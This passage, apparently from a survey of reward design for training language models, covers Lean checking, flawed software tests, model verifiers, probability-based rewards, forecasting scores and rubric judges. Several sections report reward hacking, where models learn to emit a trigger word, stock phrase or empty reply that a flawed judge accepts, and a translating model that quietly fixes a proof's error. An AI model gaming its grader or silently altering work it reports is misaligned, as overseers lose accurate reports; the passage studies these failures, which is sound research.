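However, a rule that takes much less computation did about as well without Lean. It accepted the most common answer only when enough of the 32 solutions agreed on it. In the original experiment, it accepted an answer for 89 per cent of the problems, and 97 per cent of those answers were right. Lean would be more useful on harder problems, where the most common answer is often wrong, but the translations also failed more often there. On a set of harder contest problems, the most common answer was right only 40 per cent of the time, and the Lean judge found so few proofs that it accepted no answers.

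### Checking students' proofs step by step

LeanSide, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, autoformalises whole arguments. It translates each step of a student's ordinary-language proof into Lean, tries to prove it, and translates the result back into English. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied 23 students in a linear algebra course, who submitted 137 proofs, including revisions.

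Experts judged 56 of these proofs fully correct. LeanSide wrongly reported an error in 11 of the 56 and marked 4 others incomplete, so it rejected 27 per cent of the correct proofs. It very rarely accepted any of the 81 wrong or incomplete proofs. The model judges that Grayzel and Huang and colleagues tested on olympiad proofs rejected between 8 and 22 per cent of correct proofs and accepted between 7 and 34 per cent of wrong ones. The proofs were too different for a direct comparison, but LeanSide clearly rejects correct proofs more often than it accepts flawed ones.

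Small error rates add up over a proof. LeanSide rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully, or 4 per cent. The students' proofs had about eight steps each, so if these errors were independent, 28 per cent of correct proofs (1 − 0.96⁸) would contain at least one false alarm. The actual figure was 20 per cent. Some of the rejected steps used an unusual approach that LeanSide's designers had not prepared for. Others left an assumption unstated. A student who writes P = UΣV in a course on matrices sees no need to add that U, Σ and V are matrices, but the translating model sometimes treated them as ordinary numbers.

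LeanSide changed the meaning of 22 of the 117 wrong steps when it translated them. Often the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, which left two matrices that can't be multiplied. Lean would not accept a statement containing the slip, so the model corrected it, despite instructions to preserve mistakes. Lean's kernel could then approve a step the student never wrote. Guo and colleagues excluded such steps when they measured accuracy, so the low rate of false acceptance doesn't account for them. Students usually noticed the change, because LeanSide shows its reading of each step beside the original, and some found their mistakes that way.

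Professional mathematicians had the same experience with *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026). Aristotle produced a Lean version of a proof that ChatGPT had drafted. The mathematicians noticed only afterwards that ChatGPT's proof had a gap. It needed a function that never sends two inputs to the same output, but the one it used sometimes did. This puzzled them, because the kernel had accepted the Lean proof. When they translated that proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had quietly replaced the function with one that worked. The Lean proof showed that the theorem was true, but not that ChatGPT's written argument was sound.

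Formalisation can also reveal gaps. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, while translating a paper on algebra into Lean in August 2026, found gaps in two cases of the argument that several independent AI reviews had missed. It repaired both. In this case, the author learned what had changed and could correct the paper.

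### Tests that reject working programs

Software tests check only the cases someone thought to include, so incorrect programs can pass, as Stroebl and colleagues found. Tests can also reject programs that work. Suppose a program has to show an error message when a user enters a date that doesn't exist. A test that requires the exact words "invalid date" will fail a program that shows "this date does not exist", even though nobody specified the wording.

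In February 2026 OpenAI reported faults of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems. It examined 138 problems that its models often failed to solve and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent, or about 16 per cent of the whole set) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The share among the 138 is a poor estimate for the other 362, because models are more likely to fail problems with unfair tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the set was no longer a good measure of programming ability. It then audited a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken.

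In reinforcement learning, a test like this gives a correct program a reward of 0. This encourages the model to guess what the test's author had in mind, which is a different skill from solving the problem the user described.

### Formalising physics, law and policy

Lean can check reasoning about anything people can state precisely enough. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 physics problems written in Lean and a library of units and physical laws. One problem gives an object's position after t seconds as 3t² − 2t metres and asks for its acceleration and starting speed. The Lean version assumes that the acceleration is constant and that the usual formulas for position and speed apply. A prover has to use these assumptions to derive an acceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a starting velocity of −2 metres per second.

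The kernel can confirm that derivation, but only measurement can show whether a real object moves this way. If a problem about a falling parachutist left out air resistance, Lean would still accept a valid proof of a badly wrong speed. Li and colleagues had to choose the laws, the starting conditions and the statement to prove before Lean could check anything. One expert wrote each statement, and at least two others checked it.

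Guo and colleagues mention similar work on tax, law and medicine, and suggest how a tax version of LeanSide could work. It would check whether each claim, such as that a deduction lowers someone's tax by a certain amount, follows from a particular rule and the taxpayer's circumstances. Suppose the rule allows a deduction for a room that the taxpayer uses "exclusively" for work. A program can calculate the deduction from the rent and the size of the room, but somebody first has to decide whether a study still qualifies if a guest sleeps there twice a year.

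Policies raise the same difficulty. A city might want a road charge that "does not fall unfairly on the poor". A program could check that no household earning less than a given amount would pay more than 1 per cent of its income, but the city would first have to choose the income threshold and the percentage. People who disagreed about fairness would disagree about these numbers, and a proof that the charge meets the limits would not settle their disagreement.

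Mathematicians can deal with a vague question by agreeing on a sharper one, as they did with Erdős problem 728. A lawyer often can't do the same with a vague term in a contract. If a supplier promised delivery "within a reasonable time", the lawyer can't change that to "within six weeks", because the supplier never agreed to six weeks.

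## Can a known answer or a later event supply the reward outside mathematics and code?

An exam question can have a right answer even when the subject is informal. Suppose a medical exam asks for the most likely diagnosis, and the examiner's reference answer is "iron deficiency anaemia". A student who writes "anaemia caused by a lack of iron" is right, but a program that compares the two strings would mark the answer wrong.

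To use such questions in reinforcement learning, developers need a way to recognise a right answer that is worded differently from the reference answer. They have tried having a model compare the two answers, and measuring how likely the reference answer is given the model's chain of thought. They have also asked models to predict future events and based the reward on what happens.

### Letting a model compare the answers

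Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used ExamQA, a collection of 638,000 multiple-choice Chinese college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics and psychology. They removed the wrong options so that the model had to write its own answer, and kept the right option as the reference. They found that a rule could reliably check only about 45 per cent of the answers.

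The verifier is a language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the last line matches the reference. In one version, the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In the other, the reward is the probability the verifier assigns to "yes", so a doubtful match might receive a reward of 0.6.

The first verifier was a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, and the second was a model a tenth of its size, trained on 160,000 of the large model's verdicts. The model being trained to answer the questions was also small. The ranges in the table cover three training algorithms and, for the model verifiers, both kinds of reward.

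| Training method | Accuracy on the exam questions |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0% |
| Copying reference answers, without reasoning | 23.1% |
| Reward if the response contains the reference answer | 24.2–26.3% |
| Reward from the large verifier | 26.6–30.6% |
| Reward from the small verifier | 27.3–31.2% |

The difference grew with more training. With 20,000 questions, the rule led to 26.2 per cent and the small verifier to 30.8. With 100,000, the rule's result fell to 16.9 per cent and the verifier's rose to 35.0. The rule's result may have fallen because the rule rewards any response containing the right words, so a model can earn the reward by listing several possible answers.

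Qwen2.5-72B graded the final test but had also been used to train the small verifier. If both models accept the same wrong answers, the test scores are too high. A large distortion is less likely because Qwen2.5-72B's grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's (above 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some questions may also have become unfair when their multiple-choice options were removed, because more than one answer could then be right. For example, "Which of the following is a symptom of anaemia?" has several right answers without its four options.

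For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 questions with short answers from educational websites, in fields such as physics, finance and the humanities. Their verifier, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, writes a short chain of thought before giving its verdict. In one example, the reference answer is 4.9 J and the model being graded answers 4.9 N·m. The answer is right, because a joule is a newton metre. A rule-based matcher rejected it, but the verifier accepted it.

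With this verifier, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 47.7 to 58.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Its score rose from 25.5 to 32.1 per cent in law and from 58.9 to 75.5 per cent in mathematics. Because the test is multiple-choice, a lenient judge is unlikely to have inflated these scores.

The verifier itself accounts for only a little of the improvement. Ma and colleagues took 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini had marked correct. The rule-based matcher accepted 22.2 per cent of them, and their verifier accepted 78.7 per cent. But when they trained the same model with each, it scored 58.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro with the matcher and 60.1 per cent with the verifier.

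A matcher can reject nearly four fifths of the right answers and still train a model almost as well. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question, 8 are right, and the matcher accepts 2 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. The formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero gives the accepted attempts an advantage of about 2.65 and all the others about −0.38. The six rejected right answers count as failures, but right answers still average +0.38 and wrong ones −0.38. A perfect verifier would give averages of +1 and −1, so the model learns more slowly with the matcher, but it still learns to favor right answers.

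### Which matching errors do the most damage?

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such rewards. In mathematics, rule-based matchers accept 86 to 93 per cent of right answers on average, and at least 99 per cent of the answers they accept are right. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58 per cent of right answers. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on easily overlooked settings. In one audit, four configurations of widely used matchers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

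Model verifiers tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. On the MATH-500 competition problems, one accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. A rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of right ones. There are exceptions, such as a reward model that accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones.

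If the errors are random, Gupta and Joshi explain, they multiply the strength of the training signal by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

J is about 0.50 for the model-based MATH-500 verifier and 0.90 for the rule-based one. A model should still learn as long as J is above 0, though noise can lower the final result. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, and the trained model reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent without the noise. Another model collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent.

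A checker's errors are much more dangerous when the model can learn to cause them. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers made the checker accept any response that contained a particular word. Accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent because the model learned to write the word instead of solving the problem. A different flaw that worked only half the time caused no similar drop, since the model didn't learn to exploit it.

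Real verifiers have flaws like these too. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the reward during training with GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 questions at a time. The two diverged when the verifier had been specially trained to check answers, because the model had found answers that the verifier wrongly accepted. They did not diverge with a rule-based verifier or with a verifier that had no such training. The same problem appeared outside mathematics in other experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, where models ended up producing almost nothing but a stock phrase or an empty response that the judge approved.

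High overall accuracy is therefore not enough to recommend a verifier for training. A verifier that is nearly always right can still ruin the model being trained if it reliably accepts one kind of nonsense. The rule in Ma and colleagues' experiment did modest harm, even though it rejected most correct answers. Su and colleagues' small verifier showed no sign of ruining the model in 100,000 questions, though their test relied on a related model.

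### Rewarding a chain for making the answer likely

The second approach needs no verifier. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, let the model write its chain of thought, put the reference answer after the chain, and read off how probable the model finds it. In their method, VeriFree, the reward is

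R = P(reference answer | question, chain of thought).

Suppose the reference answer is "iron deficiency anaemia" and each word is one token. One chain of reasoning mentions the patient's low iron stores and another omits them.

| Chain of thought | "iron" | "deficiency" | "anaemia" | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the low iron | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.684 | 0.88 |
| Overlooks it | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.054 | 0.53 |

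VeriFree's reward is the product, so the first chain gets 0.684 and the second 0.054. If the model instead wrote its own answer and a program accepted only this exact wording, the first chain would get 1 about 68 per cent of the time and 0 otherwise. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree gives the chain 0.684 every time, which makes the training signal less noisy.

The two are equivalent only if a single wording counts as correct. If a good chain makes the model likely to write "anaemia caused by a lack of iron" instead of the reference wording, the chain gets a lower reward because the reference wording has become less probable. Zhou and colleagues tested this in mathematics by adding equivalent answers to the training data, and found a slight improvement.

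They trained on about 61,000 of Ma and colleagues' questions, keeping only those with answers of fewer than seven tokens. VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro from 59.8 to 67.2 per cent, compared with 65.9 per cent when Ma and colleagues' verifier supplied the reward. On the law questions, VeriFree raised the model's score from 31.4 to 37.3 per cent. For two smaller models, the two methods' overall scores differed by half a point or less, so the evidence that VeriFree matches the verifier is stronger than the evidence that it beats it.

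*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average of the token probabilities instead of the product, which a single unlikely word can make very small. If three words have probabilities of 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, lowering the first to 0.01 cuts the product to a fifth of its value but the average only from 0.55 to 0.54. The disadvantage is that the average can reward wrong answers. In the anaemia example, the second chain earns 0.53 for a wrong diagnosis, mostly because "anaemia" is easy to guess after "iron deficiency".

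Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the score that the reference answer would get without any chain of thought, so the reward measures how much the reasoning helped. If the score without a chain were 0.50, the first chain would earn 0.38 and the second 0.03.

Training with this method on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on four general tests from 44.9 to 56.1 per cent. A rule-based reward raised it to 54.7, Ma and colleagues' released model scored 54.8, and VeriFree reached 52.6 in Yu and colleagues' reproduction. When Yu and colleagues went back to using the product of the probabilities, their model's score on one science test dropped from 55.4 to 33.5. They also had people mark responses to 100 questions, half of them from general subjects. On those 50 general questions, a small sample, the probability reward separated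 right from wrong responses better than the rule or the trained verifier did.

### Why long answers are harder

If every token of a five-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.59. A 100-token answer would have a probability of about 0.00003. A better chain of reasoning that raised every token's probability to 0.92 would increase the 100-token answer's probability to only 0.00024. In VeriFree, the size of the reward determines how much the model changes, so the model would learn almost nothing from the better chain.

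Taking the logarithm helps with this. The two long answers then score about −10.5 and −8.3, which is a clear difference. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, build their method, JEPO, on logarithms. For n chains, the group's reward is

log [(P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n],

where each P is the probability of the reference answer after one chain. Each chain gets credit for how much the group's reward exceeds what the other chains would have earned without it. In the anaemia example, the group earns −1.0. The chain that notices the low iron gets about +1.9, and the one that overlooks it gets −0.6.

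JEPO also trains the model to write the reference answer after every chain, good or bad. Zhou and colleagues object that this could teach bad reasoning. If a chain concludes that there are 7 apples and the right answer is 6, the model still learns to write 6 after it. VeriFree weights this part of the training by the probability of the reference answer, so a chain that concludes 7 has little effect because it makes 6 improbable.

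Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on mathematics, including long proofs, but not on medicine or law. The model trained with JEPO gave the reference proofs a higher probability than a model trained to copy them. That doesn't show that the model's own proofs were correct.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared the main variants on short mathematical answers, proofs and long answers to general requests. On short answers, they all worked about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, or slightly better. On long answers, rewarding the plain probability of the reference answer taught the model nothing. Rewarding its logarithm worked about as well as training the model to copy the reference answers, but the chains of thought shrank and stayed very short, so in effect the model had stopped reasoning and learned to imitate the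 answers. Adding rewards or penalties to keep the chains long made performance worse.

A plausible reason is that there are many good ways to write a long answer. If the reference answer is just "iron deficiency anaemia", a chain of reasoning that reaches the right diagnosis makes those words much more likely. But if the reference is a two-page legal opinion, a chain that correctly works out the six-week delivery period does little to predict the opinion's wording, so most of the reward depends on style.

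Several later methods are meant to make the signal more informative. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) have the model answer and then measure how likely that answer makes the reference answer. "Anaemia caused by a lack of iron" should make "iron deficiency anaemia" very likely, so a differently worded answer can receive most of the reward, and a partly right one can receive some. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the logarithm of the reference answer's probability because right-or-wrong grading gives two failed attempts the same score.

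Long chains of reasoning can also make the rewards almost the same for every attempt. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that as the chain grows, the probability of the reference answer often settles into a narrow range, whatever the chain contains. Methods like DeepSeek's divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so they would magnify the tiny differences that remain, including any that are just noise. A correction for this improved results by up to 4 per cent on six of seven tests. Since reasoning models improve partly by writing longer chains, this weakness could matter more than the length of the answer.

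### Waiting to see what happens

A model can also learn from questions that nobody can answer yet. To predict whether a parliament will pass a bill by June, it may weigh the governing party's majority, the mood of its members and what happened to similar bills. This reasoning is as informal as a lawyer's, but the answer is a probability, which a program can score exactly in June, when the outcome is known.

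The usual score is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so the reward in training is the score with a minus sign. If the model forecasts 0.7 and the bill passes, it scores 0.09. If the bill fails, it scores 0.49.

A forecaster can't expect to do better by exaggerating. If the true probability is q, the average score for a forecast of p is

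(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. With q = 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 averages 0.21, a timid 0.5 averages 0.25 and an overconfident 1.0 averages 0.30. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model on resolved questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and tested it on 1,265 others. The average of seven forecasts from the best trained model scored 0.190, where lower is better. The original model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the market's prices scored 0.151. Training therefore closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market.

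These scores are comparable because they come from the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that a low score may reflect only how often events happen. If one in ten of the listed events occurs, a forecaster who always says 10 per cent will score 0.09 while knowing nothing about the individual questions.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let the model find its own evidence during training by searching the web and reading pages and financial data. The model's calibration, meaning how closely its probabilities match how often events happen, improved by 30 to 40 per cent. It also learned to search less, going from 3.8 attempts per question to 2.25. It scored 0.254, better than the four leading companies' models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5. But if this is an ordinary Brier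 score, answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. The questions may have been unusually hard, but beating other models on them does not yet show that the model's forecasts are useful.

### Luck, delay and leaked answers

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast exactly but provides little information about the reasoning behind it. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and one chain of thought ends with a forecast of 0.7 and another with 0.9. The 0.9 forecast gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 70 per cent of the time. The 0.7 forecast scores better by only 0.04 on average, and it would take about 84 independent questions like this for that expected lead to be twice its standard error.

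Training methods like DeepSeek's compare attempts at the same question. If the event happens, the most extreme "yes" forecast gets the highest reward, even if its argument is careless. The model learns sensible probabilities only over many questions, as rewards for exaggerated "yes" forecasts on some offset rewards for exaggerated "no" forecasts on others.

Rewards from later events can also be slow to arrive. A question about next week's election can be scored in a week, but one about whether a new school curriculum will raise wages takes decades. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on a continuous stream of live questions and rewards it as the outcomes arrive. This approach still favours questions about events that happen soon.

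Training on past events avoids the wait for an outcome, but the outcome may already appear in the model's original training data or in a later report that a web search finds. Recalling or looking up the answer would then earn a better reward than reasoning about it. Afifi and colleagues use several filters to restrict searches to information published before each question's cut-off date. *FutureWorld* describes earlier work in which researchers collected the information in advance and gave the model a fixed text. This makes leaks easier to control, but the model doesn't learn how to look for evidence.

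### Who supplies the answer?

All of these rewards depend on an answer from outside the model. Ma and colleagues started with about 5 million web entries and used Gemini to select questions with clear, short answers, which left about 1 million. They then removed easy mathematics problems and any question that Gemini got wrong in all eight attempts or right in all eight. Eight wrong answers may mean that the question or its reference answer is faulty, but they may also mean that the question is hard. This left 230,000 questions, less than 5% of the original collection, and Gemini had answered each of them correctly at least once.

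Even an expert's reference answer can be wrong or incomplete. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16.4 per cent of a model's answers that had been marked wrong were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed. Forecasting questions have a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide whether the event has happened. A question such as "Will the ceasefire hold?" needs a rule for how much shooting counts as a breach.

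None of these rewards checks the chain of thought, so a bad argument can still receive the full reward if it reaches the right answer, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Su and colleagues' verifier is given only the last line. A probability reward is high for any chain that makes the reference answer likely, even one that only asserts it.

A model could forecast whether a court would accept six weeks from the supplier who promised delivery "within a reasonable time", and the ruling would supply a reward. But the disputes that reach a court are probably unusual. Good advice can also prevent a ruling. If the lawyer recommends delivering in four weeks to be safe and nobody sues, no court will decide whether six would have been reasonable.

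## Can a list of criteria or a learned judge stand in for a correct answer?

A parent who writes "My baby has a fever" may need to know whether to see a doctor tonight. Many different replies could be good, so a single reference answer doesn't help much in marking them. The baby's recovery is also weak evidence that the advice was good, because most babies recover after bad advice too. Research reports and essays are just as hard to mark. To train a model on such tasks, developers usually have another model judge the whole response. This judge may be trained on people's preferences, or it may apply a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted.

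### Learning from preferences

To build a preference reward model, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a model to give every answer a score, r, so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88 per cent. The score therefore measures how popular an answer would be with the people who made the comparisons, and a wrong answer that convinces them will get a high score.

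Even experts often disagree about which answer is better. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians compared answers to medical questions and all agreed in 55.2 per cent of cases. If each had chosen between two answers at random, they would all have agreed in 25 per cent of cases.

Preference models also tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a preference model to train a 32-billion-parameter model, whose responses became so long that they exceeded the tests' limits. Its score on the difficult requests in the ArenaHard benchmark fell from 71.0 to 25.8. A length penalty restored that score to 71.4, but the model's creative writing score was 42.3, down from 51.6 before training.

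### Turning criteria into a reward

With a rubric, the judge answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) describes a five-step method.

1. A strong model reads a question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 science questions.
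2. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 responses to each question.
3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each response meets each criterion.
4. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A response earns the weight of a pitfall by avoiding it.
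5. Training compares the 16 rewards with one another, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, and makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows how four invented responses score on four of the question's criteria, whose weights add up to 3.0. The last column gives each response's advantage if these four responses were the whole group.

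| Response | Uses the formula (1.0) | Recommends about 150 units (1.0) | Explains the partial correction (0.7) | Interprets the blood test (0.3) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | +1.59 |
| Full explanation, but no dose | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Right dose, briefly justified | No | Yes | Yes | No | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Recommends all 780 units | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.43 | −1.11 |

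The complete answer scores highest, as it should. But the response that never gives a dose scores higher than the one that gives the right dose, because it earns enough easier points to make up for the missing recommendation. The dangerous response still gets 43 per cent of the marks.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the response along with the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10, instead of computing this sum. This version worked better overall, and they note that fixed weights can be brittle.

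### How large are the gains?

Gunjal and colleagues compared their method with training on a judge that gives an overall mark without a rubric. The best version of their method scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so 31 per cent could mean a rise from 20 to about 26.

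In another experiment, they trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations. The judge gave one overall mark in each case, but the material it was given differed.

| What the judge had besides the question and response | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
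| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using the reference answer alone gave nearly two thirds of the improvement from the first row to the last. A rubric written without the reference answer did about as well. The best results therefore relied on somebody having written a good answer to each question. The weights seem to have mattered less, since removing the labels for importance in another test raised the score slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent.

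GPT-4o-mini graded the responses both in training and on HealthBench, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would do well on HealthBench too. GPQA-Diamond is less exposed to this problem because its questions have fixed answers. The gain there was much smaller, though the two tests also differ in subject and format.

Other judges have done well in comparisons with physicians. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), HealthBench's developers checked GPT-4.1 as a judge on about 61,000 examples and found that it matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement with other physicians in five of seven themes. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests Chinese medical models, two groups of physicians marked the same responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the groups' agreement with each other averaged 0.77, while a judge model's agreement was 0.84 with one group and 0.81 with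 the other. But high agreement on ordinary responses doesn't make a judge safe to train against, and the same is true of the verifiers that compare exam answers.

### Better questions, documents and self-grading

Later work has mostly tried to improve the rubrics. *OpenRubrics* (2025) focuses on producing many of them cheaply and keeping them consistent with people's preferences.

Zhang and colleagues at Amazon argue that a good rubric needs a good question. If the question is "explain machine learning", no rubric can list everything a good answer might contain, so the criteria end up vague. They also distinguish criteria that require the judge to know the answer, such as whether the response accurately explains why water expands when it freezes, from criteria the judge can check by reading the response, such as whether it mentions hydrogen bonding.

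The QUBRIC method rewrites broad questions as concrete scenarios. Four strong models answer the original question, and a model extracts the key points from their answers. It then writes a scenario in which one or two of these points are the core of the right answer. To write the criteria, a model looks for content that is in a strong model's response but missing from the response of the model being trained. Asking a model to narrow the question without giving it the key points had often produced questions about guidelines or documents that don't exist, and the criteria for those questions tested little more than whether the response refused to answer.

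Training on 8,000 rewritten questions raised the ArenaHard score from 71.0 to 76.5, while training with rubrics for the original questions lowered it to 68.6. QUBRIC also raised the score on a Chinese legal benchmark from 54.0 to 62.8, though the training questions were general requests. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the legal benchmark, and a different model was the judge in training. Each legal result comes from a single run. The gains were largest for open-ended writing and advice and smallest for case analysis.

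These results are encouraging for legal advice, but QUBRIC selects questions with a definite core answer. For example, it could turn whether six weeks is a "reasonable time" into a scenario where the trade's customs and two earlier rulings all favour the supplier. A model could learn from this scenario how to apply a ruling, but not what to do when rulings conflict.

Documents can also supply criteria. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge receives supporting material that the model in training never sees. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way earned 71.7 per cent of the available reward on new questions. It also improved on four mathematics and science tests, which is useful evidence because those tests have known answers. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*,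 Bi, Liu and colleagues use the rubric to guide the model's attempts as well as to mark them, and report average gains of 5.4 to 8.4 per cent over training with exact checks, depending on the subject.

A model can even grade its own work if it is given information for grading that it didn't have when writing. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model extract research goals from published papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan for each goal should meet. Qwen3-30B, the model being trained, wrote a plan from the goal alone. A frozen copy of it graded the plan using the requirements and a reference solution. The grader also had to check each relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and not wasting money or effort.

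The scores from the frozen copy of Qwen kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped rising with them. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of the model from step 100. The two judges differed most clearly on cost and effort, where Qwen's efficiency scores rose while Claude's fell, so Qwen's scores didn't reflect that the plans were becoming more wasteful.

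### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

The Decoder reported in 2025, before GPT-5 was released, that OpenAI was increasingly relying on a "universal verifier" in reinforcement learning. According to this press report, the verifier automatically rates responses, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing, and OpenAI also used it for the model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

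OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a description of such a verifier. The verifier may have supplied the reward that the olympiad team didn't explain, but the name could refer to anything from a single model with a rubric to a system that researches a subject before grading an answer. The olympiad result is also weak evidence about essays, because their readers often have no shared standard for judging them.

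### Judges that give undeserved credit

Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues developed their method, later examined its weaknesses in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained some models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and others with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same responses against the same rubrics. On responses written before the training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on 17 per cent of medical criteria and 24 per cent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 8 per cent of each.

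During training, the marks GPT-4o-mini gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria the model had just begun to get credit for and measured how much of that credit all three panel members rejected. In medicine the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent, and in science from 63 to 75 per cent. By the end, the panel thought the model was earning most of its new credit without meeting the criteria.

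The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a criterion requires a response to recommend about 150 units of bicarbonate over four hours. A judge might accept a response that meets only part of the criterion, giving the dose but not the period. It might accept "start cautiously" because it infers the dose from the context. Or it might accept any discussion of bicarbonate doses because the topic matches. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

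Using a stronger judge helped. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, between 15 and 28 per cent of new credit was undeserved, and this share did not grow during training. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. However, a stronger judge is more expensive to run, and training needs a judgment on every response.

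Developers who can't afford a better judge can at least stop training at about the right time. Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write some answers with the rubric in front of it, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. While training works, the two probabilities move closer together, because the model is learning to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's marks peaked. The weak judge's marks never indicated that it was time to stop.

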